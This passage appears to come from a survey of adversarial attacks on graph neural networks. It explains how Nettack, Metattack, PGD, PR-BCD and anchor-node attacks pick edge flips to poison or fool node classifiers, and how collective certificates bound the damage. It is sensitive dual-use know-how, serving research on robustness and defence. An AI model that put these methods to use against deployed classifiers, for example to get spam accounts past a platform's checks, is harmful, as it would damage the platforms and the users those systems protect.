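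An attack designed for many targets can also make only a few changes per target. Zügner and Günnemann report that Metattack, with 399 changes to Cora-ML, raised the GCN's error rate on the unlabelled papers from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent. That is about 200 more errors, or one for every two changes, which is better than the estimate for Nettack, but not by a large factor.

The attacker also needs control of every account they attack directly, which limits how many they can target. Influencer attacks don't require control of the targets, but they are much weaker.

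Schuchardt and colleagues calculated how many predictions on Cora-ML a few attacker nodes could put at risk if the attacker could delete up to 16 edges at each. For any given number of attacker nodes, raising the total budget beyond a certain point put no more predictions at risk. The attacker would then have to take over more nodes to do further damage.

### The cost of tracking many predictions

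Nettack is fast because it needs only one row of Â², the row that gives each node's influence on the target. The update rule works for any row, so an attacker could keep a row for every target and choose the edge that does the most damage overall. But flipping an edge can affect the prediction for every node within two steps of either end, so the attacker may have to update many rows to score one edge. If two CiteSeer papers each have 13 nodes within two steps, including themselves, and these groups don't overlap, scoring an edge between the papers involves 26 rows instead of one.

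The number of candidate edges also grows. In a direct attack on one CiteSeer paper, Nettack scores 2,109 possible edges at each step. If every paper is a target, any of the graph's 2.2 million pairs of nodes might be the best choice. With 26 rows for each pair, each step would take roughly 27,000 times as much work.

The attacker can avoid most of this computation by treating the targets separately. The running time is then proportional to the number of targets, which is manageable only on small graphs. Ngo and colleagues report that Nettack took 63 seconds to attack 50 Cora targets with five changes each, and 29 minutes to do the same on PubMed. At the same speed, attacking every node would take 57 minutes on Cora and eight days on PubMed. On OGB-arXiv, making one change per node would take nearly seven years. These estimates are rough, partly because the benchmark's targets include unusually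 many highly connected nodes.

Several computers could share the work if each attack started from a fresh copy of the graph. Sharing it is harder if each attack has to account for the previous ones, because the attacker must finish one target before starting the next.

Some other attacks are slow too. In the same benchmark, PGD took about twice as long as Nettack to attack 50 PubMed targets with five changes each. SGA, by Li and colleagues, took about 20 seconds, and at that rate it could attack every node in about two hours. But the edits for all those nodes would still have to work when combined in one graph.

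### When one target's edits help another

The five-node example shows how edits for different targets can interfere. Its edges are t–a, a–d and b–c. The features of t, a and d point to one class, and those of b and c point to the other. To make the surrogate misclassify t, Nettack added the edge t–b and then deleted t–a.

Now suppose the attacker also wants the surrogate to misclassify b. On the clean graph, b's only neighbour is c, which belongs to the same class, and b's margin, the difference between raw scores before softmax, is 1.0. Adding t–b lowers this to 0.396, so the edge harms both targets. Deleting t–a then raises b's margin to 0.444, even though the same deletion makes the surrogate misclassify t. The deletion increases t's influence on b, but it also removes a's influence and gives more weight to b's own features, and these two effects together are slightly larger.

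If the attacker runs Nettack on b alone, with a fresh graph and a budget of two, it adds a–b and deletes b–c. The surrogate then misclassifies b. Both separate attacks succeed, but they don't succeed together:

| Changes to the clean graph | Margin of t | Margin of b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| Attack on t: add t–b, delete t–a | −0.090 | 0.444 |
| Attack on b: add a–b, delete b–c | 0.640 | −0.140 |
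| All four changes | 0.213 | −0.310 |
| All four changes, then add t–c | −0.062 | −0.111 |

With all four changes in one graph, the surrogate misclassifies b but classifies t correctly again. The new edge a–b brings a back within two steps of t, and deleting b–c means c is no longer within two steps of t. Testing the attacks on separate graphs would give a success rate of 100 per cent, but on the shared graph it is 50 per cent.

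A fifth change, adding the edge t–c, makes the surrogate misclassify both nodes. The attacker needs this extra change to repair the damage that one attack did to the other. In some cases, no such repair may exist. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that an attack on one group of nodes may require certain edges that must be absent for an attack on another group.

Attacks can also interfere with each other when many targets use the same false neighbour. Nettack tends to pick new neighbours with few edges, and each extra link to such a node reduces its influence. In the earlier example, a target with three edges gained a neighbour that previously had only one, and that neighbour's features entered the prediction with a weight of 0.14. If ten such targets link to that node, the weight falls to 0.04, and with a hundred it falls to 0.009. The node also starts to pass the targets' features to one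 another. If the targets all belong to the same class, this strengthens the predictions the attacker wants to change.

Separate attacks on similar targets could easily connect them to the same node, since each attack starts from a graph in which that node still has one edge. Running Nettack in sequence on a shared graph reduces this problem because each run takes the node's new degree into account. But Nettack doesn't check whether another edge to that node would make the model classify an earlier target correctly again.

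### Weights that change during training

Nettack's fixed weights are a good approximation for one target, because changing a few edges barely affects training. But if an attack changes 399 edges in Cora-ML, as many as 798 of the 2,810 papers gain or lose an edge. Nearly every labelled paper is probably within two steps of one of these. Training on the changed graph could then produce quite different weights, which Nettack does not predict.

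Zügner and Günnemann tested how much the weights matter in a global attack. They used Metattack, which chooses edges by estimating their effect on the model after retraining, to change 25 per cent of Cora-ML's edges. They trained one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and then used each model to make predictions from both graphs. The accuracies below, in per cent, are those that Zügner and Günnemann give on their conference poster:

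| | Predicting from the clean graph | Predicting from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the clean graph | 85 | 83 |
| Weights from the poisoned graph | 52 | 49 |

A model with poisoned weights loses 33 points even when it predicts from the clean graph, while a model with clean weights loses only two when it predicts from the poisoned graph. Nearly all the damage therefore comes from what the model learned in training, and changing the same 1,995 or so edges after training would have had almost no effect.

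Metattack looks for edits that disrupt training, so it is not surprising that they do little to a model that wasn't trained on the edited graph. Other global attacks can work without changing the weights. An attacker who knows a model's final weights can look for edits that exploit them, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did against GCN-SVD.

Nettack's edits are also designed for fixed weights, so retraining may undo much of their combined effect. Olatunji and colleagues ran Nettack on one Cora node after another, and nearly all the damage disappeared when they retrained part of LLaGA on the changed graph. This result fits the explanation, but LLaGA relies on a language model, so ordinary graph networks may not recover in the same way.

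An attacker could retrain the surrogate periodically so that its weights reflect the edits made so far, but Nettack would still choose each new edit without considering how that edit would affect training.

### One degree test for all the edits

Nettack allows an edge change only if Λ, which measures how far the degree distribution has moved from the original, stays below about 0.004. Λ starts at zero for each attack made on a fresh copy of the graph, but when several attacks share one graph, all their edits count towards the same limit.

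Repeated attacks can reach the limit quickly, because Λ grows roughly with the square of the total shift in the degrees. In the earlier example of a 2,000-node graph, adding six edges to one target gave a Λ of about 0.002. A second, similar attack elsewhere in the graph would raise it to about 0.007, well over the limit, and ten attacks would raise it to about 0.18.

The attacker can get around the degree test by choosing edits that offset each other, deleting edges to lower some degrees and adding edges to raise others. If the test ignores nodes with fewer than two edges, linking to a node that has only one can also help, because that node then enters the test with a degree of two and lowers the average.

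The test therefore restricts simply repeating Nettack more than it restricts global attacks in general. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on CiteSeer with and without the test and found that the test did not significantly reduce the damage. The test is probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome.

### Nettack as a global attack

Zügner and Günnemann also tested Nettack as a global attack. For each edge change, they picked a random unlabelled node as the target and ran Nettack on it. They treated every node as an attacker node, so Nettack could add or remove an edge between any two nodes. The budget was 5 per cent of the existing edges, or about 188 changes on CiteSeer, and they applied the degree test to every attack. They repeated the attacks on five data splits and trained each victim model ten times per attack.

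For comparison, they included a simple method called DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally". DICE randomly deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. Unlike the other attacks, it has access to every node's true class. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled CiteSeer papers that each model misclassified. The Metattack row is for its strongest version.

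| Attack | GCN | Column Networks | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| DICE | 28.9 | 29.1 | 39.1 |
| Nettack | 31.9 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Metattack | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.6 |

Nettack did more damage than DICE to all three models, so choosing edits for one node at a time has some value as a global strategy. Nettack raised the GCN's error rate by 3.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for Metattack. With about 1,900 unlabelled papers, Nettack caused roughly 65 additional errors and Metattack roughly 116.

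Nettack therefore caused about one additional error for every three changes. This is similar to the rate in the 2026 benchmark, where a single Nettack edge fooled a retrained GCN on 36 per cent of CiteSeer targets. The two tests chose their targets differently, but the similar rates suggest that Nettack's edits did not interfere with each other much or do much damage beyond their own targets. Interference might be more serious with a larger budget.

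With a budget of only 1 per cent, or about 38 changes, Nettack raised the GCN's error rate to 29.0 per cent and Metattack raised it to 29.2 per cent. Metattack had a clear advantage only with the larger budget. This would be expected if the advantage comes from disrupting training, because a few dozen edges can't change the weights very much.

The way the researchers adapted Nettack also made it less effective. The GCN already misclassified 28.5 per cent of the unlabelled papers, so about 54 of the 188 random targets were probably wrong before the attack. A change aimed at such a node is wasted, and could even push the prediction towards the true class. An attacker would do better to pick nodes with few edges or a narrow margin on the surrogate, and to keep attacking each one until the surrogate misclassifies it. The test therefore gives a fair idea of what simply repeating Nettack achieves,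 but not of the best an attacker could do with it.

DeepWalk gave the opposite result. Nettack raised its error rate by 6.4 points, while Metattack had no effect, and even DICE raised it more than Metattack did. This may be because DeepWalk has no graph convolution weights for Metattack to disrupt. It learns its description of each node from the edges alone, so false edges may harm it more directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Metattack raised DeepWalk's error rate on PolBlogs from 5.3 to 59.0 per cent.

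The two attacks can be compared only on CiteSeer, at budgets of 1 and 5 per cent. Nettack did not finish within three days on Cora-ML or PolBlogs at either budget, or on any of the three graphs at 10 per cent.

Much of this delay came from letting Nettack change any edge in the graph. On Cora-ML, it had to evaluate 3.9 million pairs of nodes for each of the 399 changes. PolBlogs has fewer pairs, but its nodes have many more connections, so each pair takes longer to evaluate. According to Zügner and Günnemann, this version needs O(N³) time and memory, where N is the number of nodes.

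Limiting Nettack to the target's own edges would have made it much faster. In the 2026 benchmark, a direct attack with one change took about 0.4 seconds per Cora target, so 399 such attacks would take less than three minutes. Zügner and Günnemann did not report results for this version. It would have avoided the slow search but not the problem of training on a changed graph.

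## Attacks built for many targets

Nettack lowers the margin of one target node, whereas a global attacker sums a loss over all the nodes whose predictions matter and looks for a single changed graph that maximizes the total.

### Metattack and the effect of training

Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack for poisoning, so the loss that counts is the one after the analyst has trained on the changed graph. The attacker doesn't know the topics of the unlabelled papers. Metattack therefore trains a surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions as stand-in labels. The problem is then

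maximise over A′: L_self(θ\*, A′), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; A′, X)

L_self is the average of −ln Z over the unlabelled nodes, calculated with the stand-in labels, and L is the usual training loss. Nettack avoids this bilevel problem by fixing the weights. Metattack instead treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a training setting like the learning rate, and calculates how changing the matrix would affect the final loss.

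This is possible because gradient descent is a chain of simple steps, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(θₜ; A), where α is the learning rate. Each step depends on A, so the attacker can differentiate the whole chain. After T steps, the result is the meta-gradient:

dL_self/dA = ∂L_self/∂A + ∂L_self/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA

dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α · d[∇L(θₜ; A)]/dA

The first term of the meta-gradient is an edge's direct effect with the weights held fixed, and the second is its effect through the weights. Suppose an attacker adds an edge between two labelled papers that are far from some unlabelled paper. The edge has no direct effect on that paper's prediction, so Nettack would not choose it. But the edge changes the weights the model learns from the two labelled papers, and those weights apply to every paper in the graph.

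Metattack uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack and makes one flip at a time:

1. Train the surrogate from random weights for 100 steps on the current graph, and store the weights from each step.
2. Calculate the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Multiply each value by 1 − 2A[u, v]. This reverses the sign for existing edges, because deleting an edge lowers its entry in the matrix.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, skipping any flip that fails the degree test or leaves a node with no edges.

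The memory needed is O(N² + T · |θ|), where |θ| is the number of weights. For Cora-ML, N² is 7.9 million, and 100 copies of the surrogate's 20,153 weights add about 2 million numbers. The N² term dominates as the graph grows, and Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card.

The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after Metattack changed 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the edges. The last column is for a simpler version that also retrains the surrogate but omits the second term of the meta-gradient.

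| Graph | No attack | 1% | 5% | 10% | 10%, direct effect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 17.6 |
| CiteSeer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 28.2 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 7.7 |

Without the second term, the attack did almost nothing. The attacker therefore has to predict how each flip will affect training, not just retrain the surrogate between flips. On CiteSeer, changing 5 per cent of the edges was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that used only the papers' words.

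The attacker loses little by guessing the missing labels. When Zügner and Günnemann tested Metattack on Cora-ML with 10 per cent of the edges changed, the GCN's error rate was 34.8 per cent with the true labels and 34.5 per cent with guessed ones. Restricting the attack to 30 per cent of the nodes had a much larger effect, lowering the error rate to 21.2 per cent.

It is still unclear why Metattack's edges are so harmful. About 71 per cent of its changes on Cora-ML added an edge between nodes of different classes, and another 15 per cent deleted an edge within a class. DICE makes these two kinds of change at random, but it raised the error rate only to 19.5 per cent with the largest budget. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added edges with the original ones by path length, degree and centrality, and found only slight differences.

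They also tested approximations that add up ordinary gradients over the training steps, so that the attacker doesn't have to store every set of weights. They ran one of these on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. With 5 per cent of the edges changed, the attack raised the GCN's error rate from 13.8 to 16.4 per cent, not much more than the 15.3 per cent for DICE.

### Turning edge flips into probabilities

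Metattack needs a new training run for every flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues applied to graphs in 2019, adjusts all the possible flips together. It gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping that pair. During the attack, these numbers act as partial edges, so the loss has a gradient for each. In its basic form, PGD is an evasion attack on a trained model.

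Each round has two parts. The attacker first moves every probability in the direction that raises the loss. The probabilities may then add up to more than the budget Δ, so a projection brings them back:

pₜ = clip( pₜ₋₁ + α · gradient − η )

Here clip sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The attacker subtracts the same number η from every entry, choosing η so that the total after clipping equals the budget. Suppose the budget is two flips and four candidates have the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after the gradient step. Subtracting 0.25 and clipping gives 1 (a certain flip), 0.65, 0.35 and 0 (no flip), which add up to two.

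An edge must be either present or absent, so at the end the attacker draws several random sets of flips from these probabilities, discards any that exceed the budget and keeps the one that does the most damage.

PGD stores a probability for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that attacking PubMed this way requires around 20 gigabytes of memory. For OGB-arXiv, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 gigabytes, while a list of the existing edges takes 23 megabytes.

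Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of pairs at a time. After each update and projection, it keeps the pairs that still have a positive probability and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are still positive, it drops those with the lowest probabilities so that at least half the block is new. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and refines the probabilities of the current ones. Memory use grows with the size of the block, not with the square of the number of nodes.

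PR-BCD never evaluates most of the possible edges. OGB-arXiv has 14.3 billion pairs of nodes, so a block of one million covers 0.007 per cent of them, and even 50 new blocks would cover only 0.35 per cent. This works because an attacker needs only enough harmful edges, not the very best ones. On Cora-ML, with 10 per cent of the edges changed, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7 to 66.2 per cent and PR-BCD to 64.5 per cent. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, but that running the attack for more rounds could make up for a small block.

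Geisler and colleagues trained a model on OGB-arXiv and ran the global attack on it in less than two minutes. They also attacked a graph of 2.4 million products, where changing about 2 per cent of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60 per cent, roughly that of a network that ignores the edges. That is a small share of the graph's edges, but it amounts to more than a million added or deleted.

### Why the usual loss wastes the budget

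Most global attacks, including Metattack and the original PGD, maximise cross-entropy, the average of −ln Z over the nodes. For a single target this is reasonable, because any increase in the loss brings the target closer to misclassification or further past it. With many targets, the attacker can also raise the average by pushing already misclassified nodes further from the correct class. Geisler and colleagues noticed this problem on large graphs, where the loss kept rising during an attack while accuracy stayed the same or recovered.

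The slope of each loss shows which nodes the attacker focuses on. The table assumes two classes and gives the slope for four nodes that differ in how far the true class leads the other in raw score. A higher number means the attacker gains more by pushing that node further towards the wrong class.

| Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
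| +4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| +0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the last node, which the model already gets badly wrong.

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images, ignores nodes that are already misclassified. But it gives the same weight to every correct prediction, however confident, so an attacker can use the whole budget weakening confident predictions without making any of them wrong.

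Geisler and colleagues argue that a good loss should ignore nodes that are already misclassified and favour correctly classified nodes whose predictions are close to changing. They prove that attacking nodes in the order given by such a loss causes as many misclassifications as the budget allows, if the targets' neighbourhoods don't overlap and the budget needed to change a prediction depends only on its margin. Real graphs don't meet these conditions exactly, but the first is closer to true when the graph is large and the budget small.

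Masked cross-entropy, which is cross-entropy averaged over the nodes the network still classifies correctly, has both properties when there are two classes. It works well for attacks that make one permanent flip at a time. On PubMed, it at least doubled the damage such an attack did.

Masked cross-entropy helps PGD much less because of the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient is zero, but the projection keeps subtracting η from the probabilities of the edges that caused the error. After a few rounds, those edges are too weak, and the model classifies the node correctly again. This cycle can repeat for the rest of the attack.

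The tanh margin avoids this problem. Its formula for each node is

tanh( the highest raw score of any wrong class − the raw score of the true class )

The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens out on both sides. A node that has just become misclassified still has a large gradient, so the attack pushes it well past the decision boundary before focusing on other nodes. The next table shows the percentage of nodes that a GCN on Cora-ML classified correctly after PGD with each loss. Without an attack, the GCN classified 82.7% correctly.

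| Edges changed | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| 25% | 61.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 53.7 |

When the attacker could change 1 per cent of the edges, the tanh margin did two and a half times as much damage as cross-entropy. At 10 per cent, it did about one and a half times as much. This fits the explanation, because each wasted change matters more when the attacker can make only a few.

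The tanh margin's advantage didn't always carry over to other models. Geisler and colleagues copied the edits made with the 10 per cent budget to Soft-Median-GDC, a defence based on robust averaging. Its accuracy was 74.5 per cent with the edits chosen using cross-entropy and 75.8 per cent with those chosen using the tanh margin. The nodes whose predicted class is close to changing are probably not the same in an ordinary GCN and the defended model.

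*EvA*, the evolutionary attack from 2025, uses no gradients, so it can score each candidate set of edge flips by the model's accuracy after those flips instead of using a substitute for accuracy.

### PR-BCD on a single node

PR-BCD also works as a single-target attack if the loss covers only one node. Geisler and colleagues compared this version with Nettack on Cora-ML, setting the budget to a fraction of the target's degree, and found it slightly stronger on every model and budget they tried. But PR-BCD used the weights of the model it was attacking, while Nettack used only a linear surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, PR-BCD also beat Nettack in evasion against a GCN on two citation graphs, but not on average across models.

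PR-BCD had a larger lead over SGA, the fast attack by Li and colleagues. With a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD changed a GCN's prediction for 65 per cent of Cora-ML targets, and SGA did so for 51 per cent. On OGB-arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, the figures were 92 and 58 per cent. Geisler and colleagues suggest that SGA does worse because it searches only a small subgraph.

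The single-target version was tested on a graph of 111 million papers, against a scalable graph network called PPRGo. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, the attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. Adding the robust average to PPRGo cut the success rate to about 30 per cent.

### Limits for each node

A global budget doesn't stop an attacker from making most of the changes at a few nodes. An analyst might overlook 400 false citations spread over Cora-ML but would probably notice 40 added to one paper. In 2023, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues therefore proposed LRBCD, a version of PR-BCD that limits changes at each node as well as across the whole graph.

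The limits make the projection harder. Each flip counts against the limits of the nodes at both ends, so subtracting the same number from every probability no longer works. A simple alternative is to go through the flips from most to least probable and skip any that would put either node over its limit.

Such limits matter most when the attacker wants to misclassify a few nodes completely. An attacker who wants many errors has less reason to concentrate changes on a few nodes, since no more changes to a node are needed once the model misclassifies it.

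### Combining poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also use PR-BCD for poisoning by differentiating through training, as Metattack does. Mujkanovic and colleagues did this with PGD in their tests of defences. In *Poisoning × Evasion*, Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) let the attacker change the graph before and after training, with one budget for both stages.

The simpler method uses half the budget for poisoning and the other half to attack the trained model. A second method runs a trial evasion attack in each round of poisoning and measures the loss on the result. The poisoning edits therefore make the model easier to fool later, even if they do little harm by themselves.

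The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent. The attacker could change 5 per cent of the edges. The last column shows the better of the two combined methods. In the bottom row, the test nodes joined the graph only after training.

| Graph | No attack | Evasion | Poisoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| CiteSeer | 68 | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| PubMed | 78 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| Cora, new test nodes | 75 | 42 | 68 | 30 |

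PubMed has three classes, so an accuracy of 12 per cent is far below chance. The model was trained on only 60 labelled papers out of 19,717. Erdogan and colleagues think this explains the result, because an attacker can easily disrupt the flow of information from so few labels. Filtering the graph beforehand with GCN-Jaccard didn't help.

These attacks look much stronger than Metattack partly because they had fewer nodes to attack. The test set held 10 per cent of the nodes, so on Cora and PubMed a budget of 5 per cent of the edges allowed about one change per test node. In the 2019 experiments on Cora-ML, Metattack could make one change for every six unlabelled nodes.

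Combining the two stages also didn't always help. On Cora, a graph attention network's accuracy fell to 22 per cent under evasion alone, which spends the whole budget after training, but only to 29 per cent under the combined attack.

### A chosen set of targets

Many real attackers would want something between one error and as many as possible. A spammer with 50 accounts wants a platform to misjudge those 50 and has no interest in anyone else's. The objective is then the number of wrong predictions within a set T:

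maximise over A′: the number of nodes v in T that the model misclassifies on A′

The global methods need little adjustment, because the attacker can leave all other nodes out of the loss. In an evasion attack on a two-layer model, the attacker also has fewer edges to search, since an edge with both ends more than two steps from every target has no effect.

Wang and Gong studied attacks of this kind in 2019, in which a chosen group of malicious nodes tries to pass as benign. In partial graph attacks, proposed in 2023, the attacker instead wants as many errors as possible and targets the most vulnerable nodes to avoid wasting changes on robust ones. Choosing the targets in advance addresses the same problem as the tanh margin.

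How well an attack works depends heavily on the size of the set. Erdogan and colleagues kept the budget at 5 per cent of the edges and varied the number of test nodes. All their attacks reduced accuracy to zero on the smallest sets, but evasion weakened quickly as the set grew. Poisoning held up better, particularly on PubMed, because the same bad weights can spoil any number of predictions.

### Anchor nodes

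An attacker can also prepare one attack that works for almost any target. Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, look for a small group of "anchor" nodes. The attacker then flips the links between the target and all the anchors, adding those that are missing and deleting those that exist. On a social network, someone could take over a few accounts once and then use them against any user they chose.

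GUA finds anchors by giving every node a number between 0 and 1 and going through the labelled nodes one by one. If the current anchors don't change the model's prediction for a node, GUA finds the smallest adjustment to the numbers that changes it. It then scales the numbers to keep the group of anchors small. After each pass, the nodes with a number above 0.5 become the anchors.

On Cora, Zang and colleagues' attack used an average of 7.9 anchors and changed a GCN's prediction for 84 per cent of test nodes. In one run, six anchors were enough to change just over 80 per cent. Randomly chosen anchors changed fewer than 40 per cent, even when hundreds were used. PolBlogs was much harder to attack because its nodes have many other links, and 27 anchors succeeded only 43 per cent of the time.

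The anchors nearly always belonged to a single class, and the attack mostly works by making the model assign the target to that class. On Cora, it changed the predictions for 96.5 per cent of nodes from other classes and for none from the anchors' own class. A Cora paper has about four links on average, so eight new neighbours from one class can easily outweigh the old ones. Eight edges is more than the five allowed in the 2026 benchmark.

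*GUAP* (2023) does the same with new nodes, so the attacker doesn't have to change links between existing ones. It is also designed to leave predictions for all nodes except the target unchanged.

*Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, 2024) trains several sets of anchors together with a second network that picks the best set for each target. The table shows the percentage of test nodes for which a GCN's prediction changed under this method, MFAN, with two sets of anchors, and under three other methods. The attacker used five nodes per target on the first three graphs and ten on Facebook.

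| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUA | 77.4 | 76.6 | 50.0 | 13.1 |
| GUAP | 75.3 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 15.1 |
| MFAN | 93.8 | 92.4 | 59.5 | 27.4 |
| FGA | 95.0 | 96.3 | did not finish | 37.7 |

MFAN came close to FGA on the first two graphs, although FGA chooses new neighbours for every target and so needs control of far more accounts in total. In a separate test on Cora, Zhu found that adding a second set of anchors raised the success rate from 81 to 95 per cent, while a third set hardly raised it further. This may be because each set draws targets into one class, as the results for GUA suggest. A single set would then fail on nodes that already belong to that class, and a second set from another class would cover most of them.

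An attacker can reuse the same anchor nodes against many targets, but still attacks one target at a time. The experiments by Zang and colleagues and by Zhu change the graph separately for each target. Using eight anchors against 1,000 papers at once would take about 8,000 edge flips, more than the 5,278 edges in the whole graph. Each anchor would also gain about 1,000 links, leaving it with very little influence on any one target.

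This makes one of Zhu's comparisons misleading. With control of 20 nodes in total, MFAN changed 94 per cent of Cora predictions and PGD changed less than 1 per cent. But PGD had to produce all its errors in a single graph, while MFAN could start again for each target.

### Bounding the damage from one graph

These attacks don't show how much damage the best possible attack could do, but a collective certificate gives an upper limit. Schuchardt and colleagues build theirs from ordinary per-node certificates, but assume the attacker must use the same altered graph for all the targets.

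For an attacker who changes words, the collective certificate is the solution to this problem:

minimise: |T| − Σ tₙ

subject to: Σ bₘ ≥ pₙ · tₙ for every target n, where the sum runs over the nodes m within reach of n

and: Σ bₘ ≤ r, where the sum runs over all nodes

The attacker distributes r changes over the graph, with bₘ of them at node m. Node n's own certificate guarantees its prediction against fewer than pₙ changes. The attacker can set tₙ to 1, which counts the prediction for n as lost, only by making at least pₙ changes at nodes that can affect that prediction. The smallest possible number of predictions not counted as lost is the number certain to survive.

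Suppose there are five targets, each with a pₙ of 4, and the attacker has eight changes. Three of the targets share a neighbour, and the other two have nothing in common with any other target. Eight changes are enough to threaten any one target, so counting certificates guarantees none of the predictions. But the attacker can do no better than make four changes at the shared neighbour, which may change three predictions, and four near one of the other targets, so at least one prediction stays the same.

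Solving the problem exactly takes too long on a large graph, so Schuchardt and colleagues let all the variables take fractional values. If the attacker in the example had ten changes, the two left over would count as half a lost prediction, although they couldn't change that prediction. The result is more cautious than the exact answer, but still valid. Computing it took two seconds on Cora-ML and less than six minutes on PubMed.

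On CiteSeer, Schuchardt and colleagues used collective certification to raise the average number of word additions they could certify against from 17 to 971, with at most 21 additions per paper. The two ways of counting also ranked the graphs differently, with Cora-ML doing best when they counted per-node certificates and PubMed doing best under the collective certificate. They attribute this to the structure of the graphs, which only the collective certificate takes into account.

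Limiting how many edges an attacker can change at each node also helps the defender. For an attacker who could delete 1,000 edges from Cora-ML, allowing at most one deletion per node more than doubled the share of predictions that could be certified as robust.

This certificate offers no advantage when the attacker can add edges freely. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* handles edges added through new nodes by limiting how many each new node can have. It uses randomised smoothing, randomly deleting parts of each copy of the graph, so a false edge can affect a copy's vote only if it survives the deletions.

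In one setting for CiteSeer, each copy loses each edge with a probability of 90 per cent and each node with a probability of 80 per cent. In the certificate's calculation, a message from a new node therefore has a 0.1 · 0.2, or 2 per cent, chance of reaching its neighbour. Suppose a paper's top class leads the next by 80 percentage points in the vote. The prediction is safe as long as the chance that any false message arrives is below 40 per cent, half that lead. Ignoring indirect paths, the chance first exceeds this limit at 26 false edges, where it is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41 per cent.

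An attacker with 140 new nodes could link all of them to one paper, so a per-node certificate can't guarantee any single prediction. But if each new node can have only four edges, the attacker has 560 in total, enough to threaten 21 papers like this one at once. In tests with 140 new nodes and 100 targets, the collective certificate covered 81.2 per cent of the targets and the per-node certificates covered none.

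With only 20 new nodes, the per-node certificates covered every target, while the collective certificate covered 97 per cent because its fractional solution overestimates the damage. A defender can calculate both and use the higher figure. Both guarantees cover only evasion and apply to a model that is usually given only a small part of the graph. The researchers discarded settings that made the model less accurate than one that ignores the edges, but a model that relies so little on neighbouring nodes still loses some of the benefit of using a graph.
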